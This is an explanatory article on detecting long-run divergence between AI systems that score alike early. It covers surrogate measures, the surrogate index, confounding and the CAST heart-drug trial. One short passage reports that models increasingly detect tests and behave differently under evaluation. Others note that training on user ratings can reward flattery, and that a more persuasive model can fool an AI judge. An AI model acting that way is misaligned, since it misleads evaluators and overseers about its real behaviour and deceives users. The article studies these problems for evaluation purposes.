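# How to Detect That AI Systems With Equal Early Scores Are Heading for Different Long-Run Outcomes

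## Why systems with equal scores can end in different places

Two AI systems can tie on every score available at launch and still leave their users in very different positions a year later, because some effects show up long after those scores are collected. Developers evaluate a system mostly before its release and during its first weeks of use. They run it on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with known answers), ask users to rate its replies and count how many users come back. Buyers and regulators then base their decisions largely on those results. But an assistant that people use daily for a year may change what they can do without it, how their workplace divides up tasks, or how other AI agents around it behave.

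An early measure is anything that evaluators score before release or in the first days or weeks of use, such as a benchmark result or a week of engagement. A late outcome is the result that matters but shows only after months or years, such as a user's unaided skill or a patient's survival. A trajectory is the path of a quantity over time. An endstate is the condition that a system and its surroundings settle into if nothing intervenes. If a user's skill is still falling when it is tested after a year, the test result is a late outcome, and the endstate is the level at which the skill eventually stops falling.

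*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) describes the problem with two equations. Let X(t) be a person's state at task t (skills, habits, biases) and Z(t) be the AI system. The result of the task is Y(t) = H(X(t), Z(t)), and the person's state at the next task is X(t+1) = T(X(t), Z(t)). The full equations also include terms for the kind of task and the way the system delivers its help. Early measures mostly record Y. Two assistants can produce the same Y but change X in quite different ways, and an evaluator who looks only at Y can't detect the difference.

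### Five causes of divergence

The simplest cause is a slow change in something nobody measures. A car's speedometer reads the same whether the brake pads are new or worn, so a driver who watches only the speedometer may not discover worn pads until a hard stop. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar among cancer specialists in a North American hospital group during their first year with software that drafts radiation treatment plans. Planning became 15% faster, the plans looked better on the usual dose charts, and the clinicians' confidence rose. After a few months, some began to make remarks such as "My intuition is rusting", and one admitted to approving plans too quickly. None of this showed up in the standard metrics. The evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they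 worked, so it documents what they noticed in themselves but doesn't measure how much skill they lost.

Small effects also compound. £1,000 deposited at 4% a year and £1,000 deposited at 5% differ by less than a pound after a month. After forty years, the first has grown to about £4,800 and the second to about £7,040.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that work through long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it gets through t steps with probability p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that the chance of finishing falls to s at a length of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while one with 99.5% accuracy has an even chance of finishing a 138-step task. On a test of 500 single steps, their scores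 would differ by half a percentage point, which is about the difference that chance alone would produce between two equally accurate agents.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested several models by having them keep a running sum over many turns, with every number supplied. Most were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of these made a mistake within 15 turns on more than half of its sums. This was partly because models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own earlier ones, though models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

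Feedback is a loop in which a system changes its surroundings and those changes then alter the system's behaviour or effects. A navigation app that sends every driver down a quiet street makes that street busy, which a trial with ten drivers would not reveal. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of such a loop. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes the mechanism. A person who works something out gets an answer and also adds a little to the general knowledge that people and AI systems draw on. When good AI advice supplies the answer instead, people put less effort into working things out. General knowledge then shrinks, and the AI advice that depends on it eventually gets worse.

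A system's surroundings also include other AI agents. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The same model behaved differently among copies of itself than among models from other companies. No one could have predicted this difference by testing each model alone.

In some cases a threshold separates two stable conditions. A canoe rights itself if it leans a little, but if it leans slightly too far, it rolls over and stays upside down. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues has such a threshold. If people cut their effort readily enough and the AI's accuracy passes a certain level, the economy can tip into a state in which general knowledge eventually vanishes. Two assistants with almost the same accuracy could then lie on opposite sides of the threshold, and the more accurate one would cause the loss of knowledge. Recovering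 that knowledge is also harder than keeping it. A policy summary of the model from MIT proposes a temporary moratorium on such AI to rebuild the stock of knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy.

All of that is theory so far. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) contains a comparable tipping point in its equations, but it calls irreversible mental decline from AI use a hypothesis because hardly any long-term data exist.

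Finally, a system may behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Either way, its score misrepresents its behavior in ordinary use from the first day.

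### An invented example with two assistants

In this invented example, people use assistant A or B for the same kind of task and succeed 90% of the time every week with either one's help. Before they start, they succeed on 60% of tasks when working alone. Each week, this unaided success rate falls by 2% of its current value for users of A and rises by 0.5% for users of B. After t weeks, the rate is 60 × 0.98^t percent with A and 60 × 1.005^t percent with B.

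| Week | Aided success, A and B | Unaided success, A | Unaided success, B | Unaided gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 58.8% | 60.3% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 90% | 54.2% | 61.5% | 7.3 |
| 26 | 90% | 35.5% | 68.3% | 32.8 |
| 52 | 90% | 21.0% | 77.8% | 56.8 |

(B's growth has to slow at some point, since the formula passes 100% late in the second year.)

Suppose an evaluator gives 500 users of each assistant one unaided task at the end of the first week. The true gap is 1.5 points, but the measured gap will differ from it depending on which users are sampled and which tasks they get right. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For two success rates p and q, each from n people, it is √(p(1−p)/n + q(1−q)/n), or about 3.1 points here. A common rule of thumb is to attribute a gap to more than chance only if it is at least about twice its standard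 error. That threshold is 6.2 points here, so the evaluator will most likely fail to detect the gap.

The test found no difference between A and B, but it was too small to show that they are equal. Even with about 8,600 users in each group, which would make the first-week gap twice its standard error, the evaluator would detect the gap only about half the time. Waiting requires fewer users. By week five, with 47 weeks left in the year, the gap has grown to 7.3 points, and a test with the original 500 users per group has a better than even chance of detecting it.

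More data on aided success would never reveal this gap, because the true difference on that measure is zero in every week. Increasing each group from 500 users to a million would cut the standard error of the difference from 1.9 points to 0.04, but this would only make the evaluator more certain that the assistants are equal on aided tasks. The gap appears only when the evaluator takes the assistant away and observes what users do without it.

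### Randomised experiments, control groups and confounding

In the example, A's users and B's users were alike at the start. Outside experiments, this is rarely the case. If weaker students tend to pick A, then A's users will do worse on their own even if A teaches as well as B. This is called confounding, where something else affects both who uses a system and how well those people do, and its effect is mistaken for the system's.

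*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors whose hospitals introduced AI help for colonoscopy. When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) was 28.4% before the introduction and 22.4% after. A commentary in the journal that published the study called the drop a first real-world sign of lost skill. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study covered only nineteen doctors, so the comparison cannot establish whether the doctors lost skill.

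A randomised experiment deals with confounding by assigning people to systems at random. The assignment doesn't depend on talent or motivation, so the groups are alike on average, even in things nobody recorded, and the standard error accounts for the chance differences that remain. The control group goes without the system under study, or gets the usual alternative, and its results show what would have happened anyway.

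People change a good deal without any help, so a simple before-and-after comparison misleads. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a trial by Corbett and Tangen in which an AI argued against people's misconceptions about psychology. One comparison group had a neutral AI conversation that corrected nothing, yet its belief in the misconceptions fell by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale over the next two months. Similarly, an evaluator who compares only systems A and B will learn that B's users end up more capable, but not whether A's users would have lost the skill without any assistant.

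Schools often let researchers randomise only whole classes. Pupils in a class share a teacher, so a thousand pupils in a few classes provide much less information than a thousand unconnected pupils. This left it uncertain whether a plain chatbot harmed learning in a trial by Bastani and colleagues of two mathematics tutors built on GPT-4. On a scale from 0 to 1, the plain chatbot raised scores on aided practice by 0.137 over the control group, and a version with safeguards raised them by 0.361. On an exam without AI minutes later, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 0.054 lower than the control group. The published standard error of 0.022 suggested harm, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues recalculated the uncertainty to allow for there being only 44 classrooms and got a plausible range from −0.124 to +0.015, which includes no effect. The gains in practice remained clear after the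 same correction.

An experiment that randomly assigns individuals to A or B can also miss feedback altogether. If both groups drive on the same roads or draw on the same public knowledge, any change A makes to those shared resources affects both groups alike and cancels out of the comparison.

Trials give mixed evidence on which of the two invented assistants is closer to real ones. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people in which AI help improved performance at first, but people then did worse without it and gave up more often. However, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of trials that end in an unaided test, includes one in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of roughly 63%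 of the others. Direct comparisons of assistants like A and B are rare. According to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), apart from one experiment in secondary schools, no randomised trial of adequate size has compared how well people later work alone after using assistants that leave the thinking to them or assistants that take it over.

### Three questions that need different methods

A long enough randomised experiment can show whether the late outcomes of A and B differ. To claim that they do not differ, an evaluator must also state in advance the smallest gap that would matter, and then show that the true gap is smaller.

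Which of the two is better depends partly on values. The choice looks easy in the invented example because only one quantity changes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss a harder case, a trial by Vicente and colleagues in which medical students trained with a simulated AI that was right about most cases but consistently wrong about one type. Working alone afterwards, the students did slightly better on cases the AI had got right and repeated its mistake on others. Statistical precision can't settle how to weigh that improvement against the repeated mistake. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) want developers to state openly whose welfare they optimise for, over what period and by which values. Which system is better will also vary with the job, since an office worker who always has the assistant to hand may not miss a skill that a surgeon must keep.

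Predicting a long-run outcome early requires a leading indicator, an early measure shown to move before the outcome does. To show this, researchers need past cases with records of both. A correlation with good outcomes is not enough, because a system can improve the measure and still make the outcome worse (statisticians call this the surrogate paradox). In the simulated towns of Akkil and colleagues, the differences were visible within the first week. That is encouraging, but the researchers identified them after they knew the outcomes. A forecast written down on day three and checked on day fifteen would be better evidence.

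Each cause of divergence needs its own detection method. In the table below, a holdout is a randomly chosen group that goes without a new system for a long time so that evaluators can measure the system's long-run effect.

| Cause | Methods able to detect it |
|---|---|
| A quantity nobody measures changes slowly | Repeated tests of users without the AI; long randomised experiments with a holdout; studies that follow the same users for months |
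| Small effects compound | Long tasks and long-running agent simulations; repeated measurements that give a rate of change |
| Feedback changes the surroundings | Models that include the surroundings; experiments that randomise whole classes or towns; mixed-agent simulations; monitoring after release |
| A threshold separates two stable conditions | Mathematical models of the tipping point; stress tests that push a system and watch whether it recovers |
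| The system behaves differently when tested | Tests that closely resemble real use; examination of the model's internal workings; monitoring after release |

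## Testing whether an early measure predicts the late outcome

A surrogate is an early measure that someone uses in place of a late outcome when making a decision. Doctors use tumour size in place of survival. A company that releases an AI assistant because users rated it highly in the first week is using those ratings in place of whatever it hopes the assistant will do for them over a year. Testing whether a surrogate deserves this role takes five steps:

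1. Name the late outcome precisely enough to measure it. "The share of tasks that users complete without the assistant after 52 weeks" will do, but "skill" won't.
2. List the early measures that might predict it.
3. Draw every path by which the treatment could affect the late outcome, and mark where each early measure lies. (A treatment is any change whose effect someone wants to know, such as a drug, a training course or a new model.)
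4. Test the surrogate on past cases with records of both the early measure and the late outcome.
5. State how wrong the forecast is likely to be.

Evaluators who skip the first step mistake short-term or AI-assisted performance for lasting ability, an error *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) calls temporal collapse.

The third step needs no data and can immediately rule out a bad surrogate. For example, an AI tutor might raise scores on an exam a year later because pupils finish more practice problems, but it might also lower them because pupils stop struggling with hard ones. The number of problems finished lies only on the helpful path. An evaluator who draws both paths will see that the list also needs a measure of the harmful one, such as a short weekly test without the tutor.

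### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a good surrogate: once you know the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help you predict the late outcome. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the late outcome, then Y must be independent of W given S. To check this, researchers compare treated and untreated people who have the same value of the surrogate. If treated patients with two-centimetre tumours die sooner than untreated patients with two-centimetre tumours, tumour size fails the criterion, because knowing who was treated still helps predict survival.

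Checking Prentice's criterion requires late outcomes for treated people, which nobody has yet for a new treatment, so people deciding whether to use the treatment can only assume that the criterion holds.

A hypothetical example shows what can happen when the assumption is false. A treatment raises the share of people with a good early sign from 50% to 70%. In the control group, the late outcome is good for 80% of people with the sign and 40% of people without it. If those rates also held for treated people, the treatment would raise the share of good late outcomes from 60% to 68%. But if the treatment also does harm by another path, which lowers both rates by 15 points, the share would instead fall from 60% to 53%.

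| Group | Have the good sign | Good outcome, with sign | Good outcome, without sign | Good outcome, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Treated, forecast | 70% | 80% | 40% | 68% |
| Treated, actual | 70% | 65% | 25% | 53% |

The forecast was a gain of 8 points, but the true effect is a loss of 7. This is called the surrogate paradox. A correlation between the sign and the outcome would not reveal it, because treated people with the sign still do 40 points better than treated people without it, the same gap as in the control group. The best-known real case is heart-rhythm drugs that suppressed irregular beats but increased deaths.

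### Why correlation in individuals is not enough

A surrogate can predict very well which patients will do well and still be useless for choosing between treatments. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an example from breast cancer patients who received drugs before surgery. Across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining cancer at surgery later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. This difference between patients does not establish that a drug which clears more tumours will also prevent more relapses.

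To test a surrogate, researchers treat each trial as one data point. They plot the treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the late outcome, then calculate R², the share of the variation in late effects that the early effects account for. An R² of 1 would mean the early effects predict the late ones perfectly. In the 12 breast cancer trials, R² was 0.03, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.25.

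Buyse and colleagues give three reasons for such a gap. First, the treatment may have a direct effect that bypasses the surrogate, as in the invented example. Second, another factor, such as a less aggressive cancer, may cause both a good early sign and a long life. Third, doctors react to the surrogate. If they give stronger drugs after surgery to patients whose tumours remain, those patients may catch up, and a real early advantage disappears.

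Some surrogates pass both tests. For one type of early breast cancer, the time patients spend free of disease had a correlation of 0.90 with survival time in individuals, and the R² across trials was 0.85. This surrogate is useful because a fifth of these patients relapse or die within about six years, while it takes about thirteen years for a fifth to die.

A surrogate that passes the test can later stop predicting the outcome. In advanced colorectal cancer, an analysis of 10 trials found an R² of 0.98 between effects on time to disease progression and effects on survival. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to new drugs that patients could take after progression.

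The same distinction applies to software. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a company can release a change to an AI product based on offline tests, without an experiment on users. Evaluators usually check that an automated judge agrees with human judges on single replies, or that a benchmark ranks models as people do. Neither check shows whether a change that improves the test score will also improve the outcome for users. To find out, the company needs data on how a set of past changes each affected both the test score and the outcome for users.

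Schultzberg proves that Prentice's criterion can't replace such a collection of experiments. The criterion can hold exactly within every experiment even when early effects don't predict late ones at all across experiments. This can happen if the treatment's whole effect on the late outcome passes through the surrogate, but a one-unit increase in the surrogate changes the late outcome by a different amount in each experiment. Early effects can also predict late ones perfectly when the criterion fails in every experiment.

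Each past experiment only estimates its two effects, so noise can distort R². In Schultzberg's illustration, the true R² is 0.6, but noise in the test scores multiplies it by 0.8 and noise in the user outcome by 0.5, so the observed value is 0.24. An evaluator who ignored the noise would reject a fairly good surrogate. Evaluators can correct for it by subtracting the known measurement variances before calculating R².

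### The surrogate index

A single early measure rarely lies on every path to the late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, which the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2026, combine several measures into one prediction. They use two sets of data. The experiment records the treatment W, the early measures S and each person's background X, but it is too recent to contain the late outcome Y. An older set of records contains S, X and Y but not the treatment. The surrogate index is the average late outcome in the older records among people with given early measures and background:

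μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, older records]

The estimate takes three steps:

1. Fit a regression in the older records that predicts Y from S and X.
2. Use it to predict Y for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's.

If the regression is a simple weighted sum, the forecast effect is the sum of the treatment's effects on the early measures, each multiplied by that measure's weight. Suppose that in the older records each extra point in mathematics goes with a chance of finishing school that is 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one that is 0.3 percentage points higher. If a programme raises mathematics by 4 points and reading by 2, the forecast gain is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 percentage points. The mistaken forecast of 8 points in the earlier example also came from a surrogate index, but one with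 a single measure.

For the forecast to be right on average, three assumptions must hold:

- **Unconfounded treatment.** Among people with the same background, who receives the treatment has nothing to do with how they would have fared. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** Prentice's criterion holds for the early measures taken together.
- **Comparability.** People with the same early measures and background have the same distribution of late outcomes in both sets of data. The older records must also include people like those in the experiment.

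Athey and colleagues prove that an evaluator cannot refute these assumptions using the two data sets alone, because nobody in them has both a recorded treatment and a recorded late outcome. The evaluator has to defend the assumptions with outside knowledge.

Adding early measures makes surrogacy more plausible. In older records of honest advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. An index built from those records using clicks alone will overrate a clickbait advertisement, which gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product. Including the time people spend on the seller's website after clicking reduces the error.

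### How much early data a job-training forecast needed

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a 1980s programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. Researchers had randomly assigned people to the programme or a control group and had quarterly employment records for the next nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the late outcomes of the 5,445 people studied in Riverside County. As the older records, they used data on 13,725 people at three other sites, ignoring which of them had been in the programme. They then tried to forecast the programme's effect in Riverside from the first few quarters of data there.

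The treatment actually raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The table compares two forecasts of this effect. One carries the average effect so far forward unchanged, and the other is the surrogate index, built from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. The last column shows how much of the treatment's effect remained after Athey and colleagues accounted for the early measures. Prentice's criterion requires this to be zero.

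| Quarters of early data | Forecast if the effect so far continues | Surrogate index forecast | Effect the early measures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | −0.4 |

The estimate from six quarters of data came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the simple forecast was almost double that result. Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find, which produced a large early effect. *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, the nine-year follow-up, found that Riverside's advantage over the other sites' programmes tended to shrink.

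This is a good result, but Athey and colleagues knew that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year outcomes to compare with. Someone who had stopped after one quarter would have forecast 1.1 points and could not have detected the mistake from the data. Comparability also failed. Riverside participants did about 1.1 points worse than people with the same early records elsewhere, a gap three times its standard error. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The forecast's accuracy therefore depended heavily on that assumption, which happened to be nearly true.

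Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that a later job-training programme could use one of them.

### When something unmeasured affects both

People with more free time watch more on a streaming service and are also more likely to keep their subscription. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show how the index fails even when the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. Suppose that in the older records each extra weekly hour of viewing goes with a 4-point higher renewal rate, but viewing causes only 1 of those points and free time accounts for the other 3. If a new feature adds two weekly hours of viewing, the index would forecast a gain of 8 points when the true gain is 2.

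Prentice's criterion fails here because subscribers with the feature differ from subscribers without it who have the same value of the surrogate. Among subscribers who watch ten hours a week, those with the feature would have watched only eight without it, so on average they have less free time, and they renew less often.

Confounding can even produce the surrogate paradox. Say 80% of subscribers would never leave, and a new feature gets them to watch three more hours. The feature annoys the other 20%, who are close to leaving, so they watch half an hour less and their renewal rate falls by 5 points. Average viewing rises by 2.3 hours, but the overall renewal rate falls by 1 point.

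The first repair uses past experiments. Random assignment makes free time similar in the treated and control groups, so if features that raised viewing also raised renewals, viewing probably caused the rise. However, most product changes barely affect viewing, and some treated groups will by chance include more people with free time, who both watch more and renew more. Adding more experiments doesn't remove this confounding. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Evaluating for the Long Term* by shuffling the records of who got which treatment. No real effects remain after the shuffle, but strong relationships between metrics still appear across the fake experiments.

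Bibaut and colleagues avoid this by splitting the users in each experimental group at random into two halves. They take viewing from one half and renewals from the other. With a single early measure, the effect of viewing on renewals is

β = Σ(S₁ × Y₂) / Σ(S₁ × S₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are a group's average viewing in its two halves, Y₂ is the average renewal rate in the second half, and the sums run over all groups. (Each average is a difference from the overall mean.) Luck in one half has nothing to do with luck in the other, so it cancels out over many groups.

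This repair still assumes that the whole effect passes through the early measures, or that they reflect the rest of it well enough to stand in for it. It also assumes that an extra hour of viewing matters no more for people with a lot of free time than for people with little. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends the repair to nonlinear relationships, but its main example still needs the surrogate and the hidden factor to contribute separately to the outcome.

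An evaluator without a large stock of experiments can try to measure the hidden factor indirectly. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses two kinds of proxy, or indirect measure. In job training, the hidden factor might be ability or motivation. One proxy could be a test score from before the programme, which the training can't have changed. The other could be a later survey of people's confidence in looking for work, as long as confidence doesn't affect earnings beyond what their job history already shows. Neither proxy needs to be accurate, but together with the recorded background they must capture all the hidden confounding. When Hung and Chen applied the method to Job Corps, a US training programme, it came close to the experimental result in cases where the standard index was biased.

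Noise in the early measures can also make a forecast understate the long-run effect. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) considers a true surrogate, such as a customer's satisfaction, that can't be observed directly but affects proxies such as clicks, visits and searches. With k equally noisy proxies, the forecast effect shrinks to a fraction kσ²/(kσ² + ν²) of the true effect, where σ² is the variance of the true surrogate and ν² is the variance of the noise in each proxy. If ν² is four times σ², one proxy recovers 20% of the effect, ten recover 71% and a hundred recover 96%. This calculation assumes that the noise in each proxy is independent of the noise in the others. If all the proxies come from the same app and share the same error, adding more won't remove it.

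Lal and colleagues also assume that the whole effect passes through the hidden surrogate, and Hung and Chen likewise assume that there are no direct effects. Adding measures of clicks, visits and searches does not help detect a harm that affects none of them.

### When the treatment continues after the experiment

A new recommendation system or AI assistant keeps affecting people for as long as they use it, whereas a job-training course ends and researchers can then follow its consequences. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that, for a continuing treatment, the surrogate index forecasts what would happen if the treatment stopped on the day researchers measured the surrogate, rather than if it continued.

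In the invented example, the unaided success rate of assistant A's users fell from 60% to 54.2% after five weeks and to 21.0% after a year. Suppose an evaluator builds an index from older records of people who don't use an assistant and whose success rates stay constant. Based on the week-five result, the index would forecast 54.2% after a year, because people in those records who start at 54.2% stay there, and so it would miss the decline over the other 47 weeks.

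Tran and colleagues instead learn from the experiment how people change from one period to the next under the treatment, then apply that change repeatedly. In the example, the evaluator would find that each week's rate is 98% of the previous week's, apply that decline 52 times and get the correct 21.0%.

This method needs neither the surrogacy assumption nor older records, but it does assume that the measurements include everything about a person's present condition that affects the next step, and that the treatment's effect on each step will stay the same. The forecast would be too pessimistic if A's users started practising on their own once they noticed the decline, and too optimistic if they stopped trying altogether below 40%.

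Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) take a similar approach in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, assuming that earlier treatment affects later outcomes only through what is measured at intermediate dates. They tested the method on two long experiments at the messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users. Their estimates had 59.8% less bias on average than those from two simpler methods, one of which assumed that the early effect would stay constant.

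### Stating the error

An overall rate of agreement can make a surrogate look better than it is. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared a surrogate index with two-month results in 200 experiments at Netflix, and the two agreed about 95% of the time. But only 79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index had a clearly positive result at two months, and it would have launched only 65% of the changes that did. If the 95% refers to launch decisions, these figures imply that about one change in ten had a clearly positive result, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month results about 90% of the time.

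It is therefore better to report the number of good changes the surrogate rejects separately from the number of bad changes it accepts. Accepting bad changes matters more if the late outcome is hard to reverse.

The index also tends to look too precise. Its predictions vary less from person to person than real outcomes do, so its standard errors are smaller. Those standard errors are correct if the assumptions hold, but they leave out the chance that the assumptions are false. Sigerson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities, report this as a common concern. An evaluator can address it by publishing a second range that shows how far a direct effect of a given size would move the forecast. In the first invented example, a harmful direct effect of more than 8 points would have reversed the forecast.

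### Using surrogates for AI systems

The same statistical methods apply to AI unchanged, but there is much less evidence from past cases. According to Sigerson and colleagues, learning an index purely from experiments requires at least as many long-run experiments as the index has early measures, and many online platforms have too few. Long randomised comparisons of AI assistants are even rarer. An evaluator with results from three such trials could estimate weights for at most three early measures, and the estimates would be very imprecise.

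Those past cases also have to resemble the new one. The workshop experts generally agreed that a surrogate works only among experiments of the same kind, and that it can go out of date as the experiments change. This is a serious problem with new AI models. People may have returned to an older assistant every day because it helped them learn, but return to a stronger one every day because they can no longer manage without it. Daily use would then be a good sign for the older model and a bad sign for the stronger one, and comparability would fail. Tests go out of date too. *Position* (2026) estimates that a fixed benchmark stays useful for six to twelve months, after which its questions are likely to have entered the models' training data.

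Optimising a surrogate can break its link to the outcome even if the model stays the same. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where people active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60. If the platform starts sending everyone a notification on day 7, activity that day will rise for a reason that has little to do with day 60. Similarly, first-week ratings may have reflected how useful an assistant was until its developer began training on them. Training favours anything that raises the ratings, including flattery, and the old correlation weakens whenever ratings rise without any benefit to the user. A surrogate therefore needs a new test after developers train on it, and it is wise to keep some early measures out of training.

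AI judges add an error that more test questions can't remove. Schultzberg shows that a judge equally accurate for the old and new models only rescales the difference between them, but a judge whose accuracy differs between the models can reverse it. Suppose 60% of the old model's replies are good and 58% of the new model's are. The judge accepts 90% of good replies from either model, but it accepts 10% of the old model's bad replies and 20% of the new model's, because the new model is more persuasive. The old model then scores 58.0% and the new one 60.6%, so the worse model gets the higher score.

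Schultzberg also applied a decision rule to 183 past changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of experiments from a news website. The rule could release a change, reject it or send it to a live experiment. The early effects predicted the later ones so weakly that deciding from them alone would have been mostly guessing, so the rule sent all 183 changes to experiments.

Even a surrogate that passes its tests may later become worse at predicting the late outcome. A company that releases changes on early scores alone would miss this, because it stops collecting late outcomes. Schultzberg proposes picking some of the approved changes at random and running experiments on them anyway. For an outcome such as unaided skill, each experiment would have to last for months, and the company would release other changes based on the same surrogate while it waited for the results.

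## How drug regulators check early measures against later outcomes

Drug regulators have approved medicines on early measures for decades, and in many cases researchers later counted the deaths. Medicine therefore has early and late results for the same treatment, which AI evaluators mostly lack. The heart-rhythm drugs mentioned earlier are the clearest case, because almost everyone had thought the early measure was safe to rely on.

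### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many heart attack survivors have premature beats, extra contractions that start in the heart's lower chambers. By the 1980s, studies had found that survivors with more of these beats were more likely to die, even among those whose hearts pumped equally well. Sudden deaths often come from a chaotic rhythm in the same chambers. A drug that stopped the premature beats therefore seemed likely to prevent some of the deaths.

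Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, stopped premature heartbeats very effectively, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved both for certain rhythm disorders. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that doctors also widely prescribed them for harmless premature beats, and that advertisements played down the drugs' known tendency to cause new rhythm problems. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them.

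There was already a reason for doubt. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, did reduce deaths after a heart attack, but nobody knew whether they did so by suppressing premature beats or in some other way. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute therefore ran a pilot study of about 500 patients to check that drugs could suppress the beats, and in 1987 began enrolling patients in a full trial to find out whether suppression saved lives. The trial's official summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes how the researchers chose patients:

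1. They recorded each patient's heartbeat for at least 18 hours and looked for six or more premature beats an hour. The heart also had to pump out no more than 55% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat, or 40% if the heart attack was at least 90 days old.
2. They gave every eligible patient a drug, with no placebo, and checked how well it worked.
3. They kept only patients who tolerated the drug and whose premature beats fell by at least 80%. Short runs of rapid beats had to fall by at least 90%.
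4. They randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

*Preliminary report* (1989) records that the researchers randomised 1,727 of the first 2,309 recruits. They randomised only patients in whom the surrogate had improved.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated, and the gap is four times its standard error. The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989. The final count included a few more patients and deaths:

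| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The drugs caused the kind of deaths they were supposed to prevent. They must have affected survival by some path other than premature beats, and Prentice's criterion rules out such a path. Maloney suggests that the drugs may have turned harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or made the heart more likely to fail when its blood supply dropped, but the final analysis left the mechanism unexplained.

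Other early measures didn't reveal the danger either, since fainting, new heart failure and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that the manufacturers' earlier records of more than 3,000 patients contained no sign of it. One likely reason is that people with heart disease often die of it, so a few more deaths don't stand out without a control group.

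A third drug, moricizine, had not shown the same harm by 1989, so the trial continued with a new design that compared it with a placebo from the first dose. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the researchers stopped early because too many patients on moricizine died in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit looked unlikely. The original design could not have measured those early deaths properly, because everyone took a drug during the first weeks.

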